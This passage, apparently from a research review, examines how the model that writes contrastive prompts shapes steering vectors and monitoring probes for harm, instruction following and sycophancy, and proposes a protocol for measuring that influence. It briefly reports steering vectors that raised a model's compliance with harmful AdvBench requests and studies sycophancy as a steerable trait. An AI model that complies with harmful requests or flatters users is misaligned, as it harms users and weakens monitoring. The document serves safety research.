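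Effects on a task unrelated to the extraction are even harder to explain by a shared rubric. With a coefficient of 1, the "inventive" vector raised Qwen's compliance with the harmful requests in AdvBench from 25.3% to 29.8%, and the "consistent" vector lowered it to 20.5%. If Feng and colleagues used all 520 requests, the gap of 9.3 points is about 3.5 standard errors, so it is probably not chance. The vectors evidently change more than the advice that Claude's rubric rewards. But directions for novelty, recklessness or ignoring rules could each produce this result, and Feng and colleagues did not predict it in advance. As Venkatesh and Kurapath argue, different vectors can have almost the same effect on a model's outputs, so even many such tests would narrow the possible meanings without identifying a single one.

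Outside data can also reflect a model's interpretation of the concept. GPT-4o labeled the conversations in Checkervarty's high-stakes evaluation sets, which exclude any it rated between the two extremes. For harm and instruction following, two models had to agree on each label, and Checkervarty checked 30% to 40% of the samples by hand. Claude Opus 5 later reviewed disputed labels in two of the sets and rejected about a fifth of them in the tool-calling set and a sixth in a set of harmful and harmless chats. Most of the rejected labels in the chat set described the user's request instead of the assistant's reply, so a probe that classified those replies correctly would lose points.

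## How can the influence of the writing model be measured and reduced?

A remedy can make a direction more accurate without making it less dependent on the generator. Researchers have tried changing the generator's instructions, mixing several generators, filtering their text and computing the direction differently. They have mostly reported accuracy, so readers often have to calculate the effect on the generator's influence themselves.

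### Better instructions to the generator

The easiest remedy is to ask for pairs that differ only in the trait. Ekin and Gandelsman publish the full prompt they gave GPT-4.1-mini. Both sentences in a pair must have the same grammatical structure, subject and setting, and differ only in the words for the concept. The model must first classify the concept as one that can apply to anything, such as brightness, or only to certain subjects, such as smiling. For brightness, it must vary the subjects widely so that no single subject becomes tied to the concept. For smiling, it must use neutral nouns such as "person" and leave out age, gender and ethnicity.

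Pairs written without such rules can look sensible but differ in many ways. One formality pair from Venkatesh and Kurapath contrasts drafting a professional email about quarterly performance with texting a friend about the quarter. The recipient and medium change along with the formality, and the length probably does too. Asking for a formal and an informal email to the same colleague would remove most of these differences.

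The choice of generator matters even with a good prompt. Strict rules remove only the differences that someone thought to list, and they let the generator choose the opposite pole. Ekin and Gandelsman contrast smiling with a neutral face in one example and with frowning in another. In preliminary tests, they also found that smaller models wrote more repetitive pairs, which weakened the balancing.

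Their other remedy, averaging only the tokens that express the concept, works only when a word such as "young" marks the trait. A persona vector averages over a whole answer, in which no single token expresses malice. Attention can also carry information about "woman" into the vector for "young" when the two words are neighbours, so this method works best with balanced pairs.

For probes, it helps to tell the generator which kinds of conversation to write. Checkervarty's detailed prompt listed the kinds by number, and each request asked for only one. With 590 examples, the detailed prompt raised AUROC for instruction following by 0.14 to 0.18 over the general prompt for three of the four generators, but by 0.03 for Nemotron. The gain was 0.03 to 0.11 for high-stakes situations and at most 0.03 for harm, where Llama's probes got slightly worse.

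The list did not reliably make the generators more alike, as the gaps between the best and worst generator show:

| Concept | Average AUROC, general prompt | Average AUROC, detailed prompt | Gap between generators, general prompt | Gap between generators, detailed prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-stakes | 0.88 | 0.93 | 0.058 | 0.022 |
| Harm | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.023 | 0.050 |
| Instruction following | 0.71 | 0.84 | 0.124 | 0.222 |

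For instruction following, the gap between generators widened because Nemotron barely benefited from the detailed prompt. Among the other three generators, the gap fell from 0.124 to 0.091. A detailed prompt is therefore a good way to improve a probe, but it can make the choice of generator matter more.

Checkervarty also wrote the list knowing how the evaluation sets were built. A company that monitors its own product may know its conversations that well, but someone who wants to detect a behaviour that no one has seen yet does not have such knowledge.

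A shorter description can be enough if it includes the details that the label depends on. Checkervarty wrote a short prompt for each of the fourteen evaluation sets, with one sentence for the situation and one for each label. With 540 examples, the probes from these prompts came within 0.03 of those from the detailed prompt on eight sets and beat them on two. They did worse, by up to 0.23, on the four sets where the short prompt left out something that the label depended on.

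Prompts based on real samples can work even better. For six evaluation sets, Claude Opus 5 read the data and wrote five prompts of about 500 words each, which DeepSeek-V4-Pro used to generate examples. The examples from the best of the five prompts matched or beat every earlier generated set. On the set of harmful and harmless chats, the fitted learning curves approached an AUROC of 0.87 to 0.92, compared with 0.71 to 0.79 for the four generators with the detailed prompt.

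These results probably overstate what real samples can add. Claude read the evaluation files, so its prompts could reproduce their peculiarities, including the chat set's labels, which apply to the user's request instead of the reply. Checkervarty says that such prompts raise performance by up to 0.23, but that figure is the gap between the best and worst of the five prompts for one set, not an improvement over the detailed prompt. Claude had also deliberately made four of the five differ from the real data. For another set, all five prompts scored within 0.01 of each other.

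Testing a probe on kinds of generated conversation that it was not trained on can also show how complete such a list needs to be. If its AUROC is T and there are K kinds in total, Checkervarty estimates that a mixed training set needs about

R = 1 + 2(K − 1)(1 − T)

times as many examples as a set containing only the kind being tested. If the kinds are interchangeable, T is 1 and so is R. If they have nothing in common, T is 0.5 and R equals K. The estimate was within a factor of two on twelve of fourteen sets of real samples, but on only eight of thirteen generated ones. For instruction following, generated samples gave an estimate of 3.0, while the measured median was 6.3. The rule is too rough for planning a budget precisely, but a low T does suggest that a generator has to get every kind right.

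### Pooling, filters and adversarial rounds

Using several generators should help if they make different mistakes. Checkervarty pooled 50 examples from each of the four generators, all written with the general prompt. For high-stakes situations, the average AUROC rose from 0.838 with one generator to 0.939 with all four. The pool also had four times as many examples, but that can't explain the whole gain, because 590 examples from the best single generator reached only 0.900 with this prompt.

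Pooling examples from four models made no clear difference for harm. For instruction following, the pool did worse than Llama's examples alone on four of the six evaluation sets. Llama wrote much better examples than the other models at small sample sizes, so pooling diluted them with poor data.

Moskvoretskii and colleagues got a similar result when they combined three ways of eliciting a trait. In Apertus-8B, the average steering effect was 18.4 for vectors from descriptions, 18.5 for narration, 12.2 for dialogue and 17.8 for all three together. Pooling avoided relying on dialogue, the weakest method, but did not beat the other two.

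Pooling also leaves in any bias that the generators share, as in the earlier illustration with two generators. There is some evidence that they share biases. *MineTheGap* (2025), a method for finding prompts that expose biases in image generators, collected 100 prompts from each of three language models: Llama, Qwen and LLaDA. The three sets were more similar to each other than to 100 captions from COCO, a standard collection of captioned photographs. However, the models were all pursuing a goal that the caption writers did not have, so a better comparison would have people write prompts for the same task.

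Filtering has had no measurable effect so far. Checkervarty removed the examples that a classifier could label from their words alone, and separately balanced the shapes of the conversations. The first filter changed the average AUROC by −0.0001 and the second by 0.0021, both less than their margins of error. But these tests used data from adversarial rounds, in which many examples were already nearly identical to another example with the opposite label. Filters might do more for ordinary generated data, where examples with opposite labels differ more in wording.

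In an adversarial round, an attacker model writes conversations that it expects the current probe to misclassify. GPT-5.1 then decides the correct label for each one. Checkervarty kept the cases in which the judge was confident and disagreed with the probe, added a minimally edited twin for each, and trained a new probe. Each of the four generators took a turn as the attacker for ten rounds:

| Concept | AUROC at the start | After ten rounds, attacker knows only the concept | After ten rounds, attacker has the list of kinds | Best ordinary set of 590 examples |
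|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-stakes | 0.850 | 0.859 | 0.902 | 0.948 |
| Harm | 0.876 | 0.888 | 0.878 | 0.907 |
| Instruction following | 0.742 | 0.785 | 0.867 | 0.932 |

Most of the improvement depended on the list of kinds, which also helps without an attacker. For instruction following, about 250 adversarial examples did as well as 170 to 350 examples from the detailed prompt, so the rounds can be efficient. But they add another model's interpretation of the trait. If GPT-5.1 misunderstands the trait, each round trains the probe to repeat the mistake.

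### Separating what different contexts share

Another approach is to leave the text as it is and change how the direction is computed. Karlekar, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Do You CARE to Generalize?*, divide the training examples into contexts, such as different styles of prompt. Their method, CARE, fits one direction that all contexts share and an additional direction for each context. The probability that an example from context z shows the concept is

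p = σ(w₀·h + w_z·h + b)

where σ turns a score into a probability as in a logistic probe, w₀ is the shared direction, w_z is the direction for context z, and b is a constant. Both directions have length 1, and w_z is at right angles to w₀. In outline, training minimises

λ₁ × (error of both directions together) + λ₂ × (error of each w_z alone) + λ₃ × (unevenness of the error of w₀ across contexts)

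The λs are weights, some of which can be zero. One way to measure unevenness is the variance of the error between contexts. Penalizing this variance discourages a shared direction that works well in one context only because of some regularity in that context.

One test used harmful and harmless requests, some direct and others framed as role-play or hypotheticals. In the training data, 95% of the harmful requests had such a framing and 95% of the harmless ones were direct, so a probe could do well by detecting the framing. A generator that writes one pole in a distinctive style creates the same problem. These are the accuracies in Gemma-2B, in percent:

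| Method | Same pattern as in training | No pattern | Pattern reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | 94.7 | 69.3 | 44.0 |
| Logistic regression | 94.5 | 70.8 | 46.5 |
| CARE, shared direction only | 91.0 | 86.8 | 81.5 |
| CARE, both directions | 96.7 | 70.4 | 43.4 |

The shared direction loses a little accuracy when the pattern holds but keeps most of its accuracy when the pattern reverses. It reached 79.7% accuracy on a separate dataset, compared with 66.5% for the best other method. One of CARE's two versions was significantly the most accurate in 28 of the 30 combinations of task, model, layer and test. For steering, CARE was best in 19 cases and difference of means in 11.

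The shared direction can be the most accurate method and still be too inaccurate to be useful as a refusal probe. In Qwen2.5-7B, it scored only 44.5% at one layer and 51.5% at another when the pattern reversed.

It is also unclear how much CARE relies on knowing the contexts. Karlekar and colleagues randomly changed some of the context labels in a task about singular and plural subjects. In Ministral-3B, the shared direction's accuracy on the reversed test was 77.6% with the correct labels and at least 72.4% at every level of corruption, even when half of the labels were wrong and so, with two contexts, carried no information. Logistic regression scored 7.2% on this kind of test in the main experiment. This suggests that much of the advantage over logistic regression comes from something other than the context labels, perhaps from fixing the lengths of the directions, although Karlekar and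 colleagues interpret the result as a sign of robustness.

CARE could treat each generator as a context, but no one has tested this. Every generator would have to write both poles, since otherwise its identity would reveal the label. Only the direction shared across generators would be useful for monitoring, because none of them writes real users' conversations.

A bias common to all the generators would survive. Suppose that the direction from generator i is

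vᵢ = c + u + rᵢ

where c is the trait, u is the common bias and rᵢ is specific to that generator. In this setting CARE can separate rᵢ from the rest, but u separates the poles equally well for every generator, so the penalty for unevenness gives no reason to remove it. Karlekar and colleagues' proof that the method recovers the right components assumes that the context-specific parts average to zero, which means that anything with a nonzero average counts as part of the concept.

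### Relying less on written pairs

Researchers can also limit how freely the generator writes. In AutoLexSteer, by Wang and colleagues, the prompts are guessing games instead of scenes or instructions. To steer from "treasury" to "bank", the positive prompt might list the clues "money, finance, teller, account" and the negative one "money, finance, bonds, reserve". The shared clues keep the topic the same, and the list format leaves the generator little room to add its own tone or favourite phrases.

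For single words, the process is largely automatic. WordNet, a database of English words organised by meaning, supplies related words. GPT-4o selects suitable ones and writes 500 pairs of clue lists for each pair of words. Four filters remove lists that give away the answer, fail GPT-4o's checks, look alike to the target model or nearly repeat each other. About 130 pairs remain.

Wang and colleagues also used the method on behaviours, including honesty as opposed to sycophancy. In response to leading claims, steering with the clue-based vector raised Llama-3.1-8B's honesty score from 0.39 to 1.54 on a scale from 0 to 2, while a vector built from existing multiple-choice questions raised it to 1.24. On prompts where agreement was appropriate, such as an opinion that exercise is healthy, the clue-based vector caused less needless disagreement, scoring 0.30 compared with 0.62.

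This reduces the influence of GPT-4o's prose style but not of its word associations. GPT-4o also judged the results and wrote the prompts where agreement was appropriate. The filter for near-synonyms rejected useful clues for behaviours, such as "truthful" for honesty, so Wang and colleagues turned it off. They also chose the contrasting words by hand, using "sycophantic", "hedge" and "sidestep" for honesty. That choice could matter a lot, because for the three target words they show, the vectors built against different contrasting words had cosine similarities of only about 0.3 to 0.4.

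*Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (Akar, 2026) searches for text that reproduces an existing vector, such as one for answering in German. That vector came from contrasting examples, so the method does not avoid written pairs altogether.

### A protocol for measuring the influence

A study needs several sets of prompts from each generator to separate the generator's tendencies from chance variation between sets. For example, to measure how much the generator affects a sycophancy vector in one target model, a researcher could give three similarly capable generators from different companies the same description and template four times each, in separate conversations. The researcher would then extract one vector from each of the twelve resulting sets.

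The target model has to write only 2,400 responses at the usual 200 per set, as many as Lu and colleagues collected for each trait.

To measure the writing model's influence, researchers must keep everything else the same, including the layer, the tokens and the way the direction is computed. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) compares difference of means with logistic regression on the same data. The two directions had average cosines of 0.94 to 0.99 in three cases, but only 0.80 for honesty in a Qwen model. Prompt formats matter more. In *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, vectors from different formats without a filled-in answer had cosines of only 0.32 to 0.44. A researcher who changed the format along with the writing model could easily mistake one effect for the other.

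Twelve vectors give 66 pairwise cosines, which can be compared according to whether the two vectors come from the same generator (18 pairs) or different generators (48 pairs). *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* (2026) makes the same kind of comparison for 25 vectors, with 36 pairs within the same bias and 264 between different biases.

The two averages give an estimate of the generator's contribution. Suppose that each vector consists of a part common to all twelve, with length 1, a part specific to the generator, with length g, and a part specific to the prompt set, with length e. If these parts are at right angles,

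average cosine within generators = (1 + g²) / (1 + g² + e²)

average cosine between generators = 1 / (1 + g² + e²)

g² = (within / between) − 1

If the averages are 0.90 within a generator and 0.75 between generators, g² is 0.2. The generator's part is then about 0.45 times as long as the common part, and the prompt set's part is about 0.37 times as long.

To check whether the difference could be due to chance, the researcher can regroup the twelve vectors at random and see how often the difference is at least as large. There are 5,775 ways to divide them into three groups of four. With only two vectors per generator, there would be 15 ways, so even the most extreme result would have a 1 in 15 probability of arising by chance.

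The cosines should also be compared with those between vectors for different traits. In *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, difference-of-means vectors for different types of cue, taken at a common layer, had an average cosine of 0.88 in two models and 0.71 in a third. A cosine of 0.88 between two generators' sycophancy vectors would be weak evidence that they represent the same trait if each also had a cosine of 0.88 with a vector for humour.

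A crossed test should then evaluate each vector, both as a detector and for steering, on held-out material from all three generators. Suppose the detectors average an AUROC of 0.93 on texts by the generator that wrote their training prompts and 0.85 on texts by the other two. The difference of 0.08 is an own-generator advantage. If one generator writes better training prompts or easier tests, both averages rise equally and the difference stays the same.

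In steering tests, the vectors need equal lengths, and the judge needs a rubric that none of the generators wrote. Some test questions should differ from the extraction material. Venkatesh and Kurapath, for example, held out 50 prompts that included changes of topic and genre.

The judge should score agreement with false claims, flattery and emotional validation separately, because an overall sycophancy score can hide differences among them. If one generator's vectors mostly increase flattery and another's mostly increase agreement with false claims, the generators have interpreted the description of sycophancy differently, even if the overall scores match.

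Comparing generators can't reveal a bias they all share, so people who haven't seen the generated prompts should write test examples of both poles from the same description, including subtle cases. Several people should write them, since one person's habits could also bias the test. With 100 examples at each pole, an AUROC near 0.85 has a standard error of about 0.03, so small gaps between generators may be noise. If the same people also write a few sets of contrasting instructions, the researcher can check whether the vectors from model-written instructions are closer to each other than to the vectors from human-written ones.

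The combination of results matters more than any one of them:

| Result | Likely explanation | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Cosines are high within and between generators, clearly lower between traits, and the vectors work on human data | The generator makes little difference for this trait and target model | Use any of the three |
| Cosines are high within generators and low between them, but all the vectors work on human data | The vectors contain parts specific to each generator that these tests don't depend on | Use them for the tested purpose, but don't interpret their angles with other concepts |
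| Cosines are low both within and between generators | Each set of prompts adds a lot of variation | Combine more sets from each generator before comparing |
| There is a clear own-generator advantage | The vectors rely on the generator's habits | Balance the pairs, and test on material from other sources |
| Overall scores match but facet scores differ | The generators interpret the trait differently | Make the description more specific, or extract a vector for each facet |
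| The generators agree with each other, but their vectors fail on human data | The generators share a bias, or the human examples are harder | Train a probe on part of the human data to see what accuracy is possible |

In the last case, if a probe trained on some of the human examples does well on the others, the problem lies in the generated prompts, not in the difficulty of the human examples. Adding a fourth generator probably won't fix it. Reading the misclassified examples may suggest a cause, such as a tendency to write every sycophant as enthusiastic.

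The researcher can then rebuild the vector with that feature balanced between the poles. *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* includes such a test of whether its bias directions merely predict the letter of a multiple-choice answer. The rebuilt directions had cosines of 0.72 to 0.91 with the originals, so letter prediction was not the main component. But at 0.72, the part of the new direction perpendicular to the old one is almost as long as the parallel part. A researcher who finds a change that large should use the balanced vector and repeat the tests on human data.
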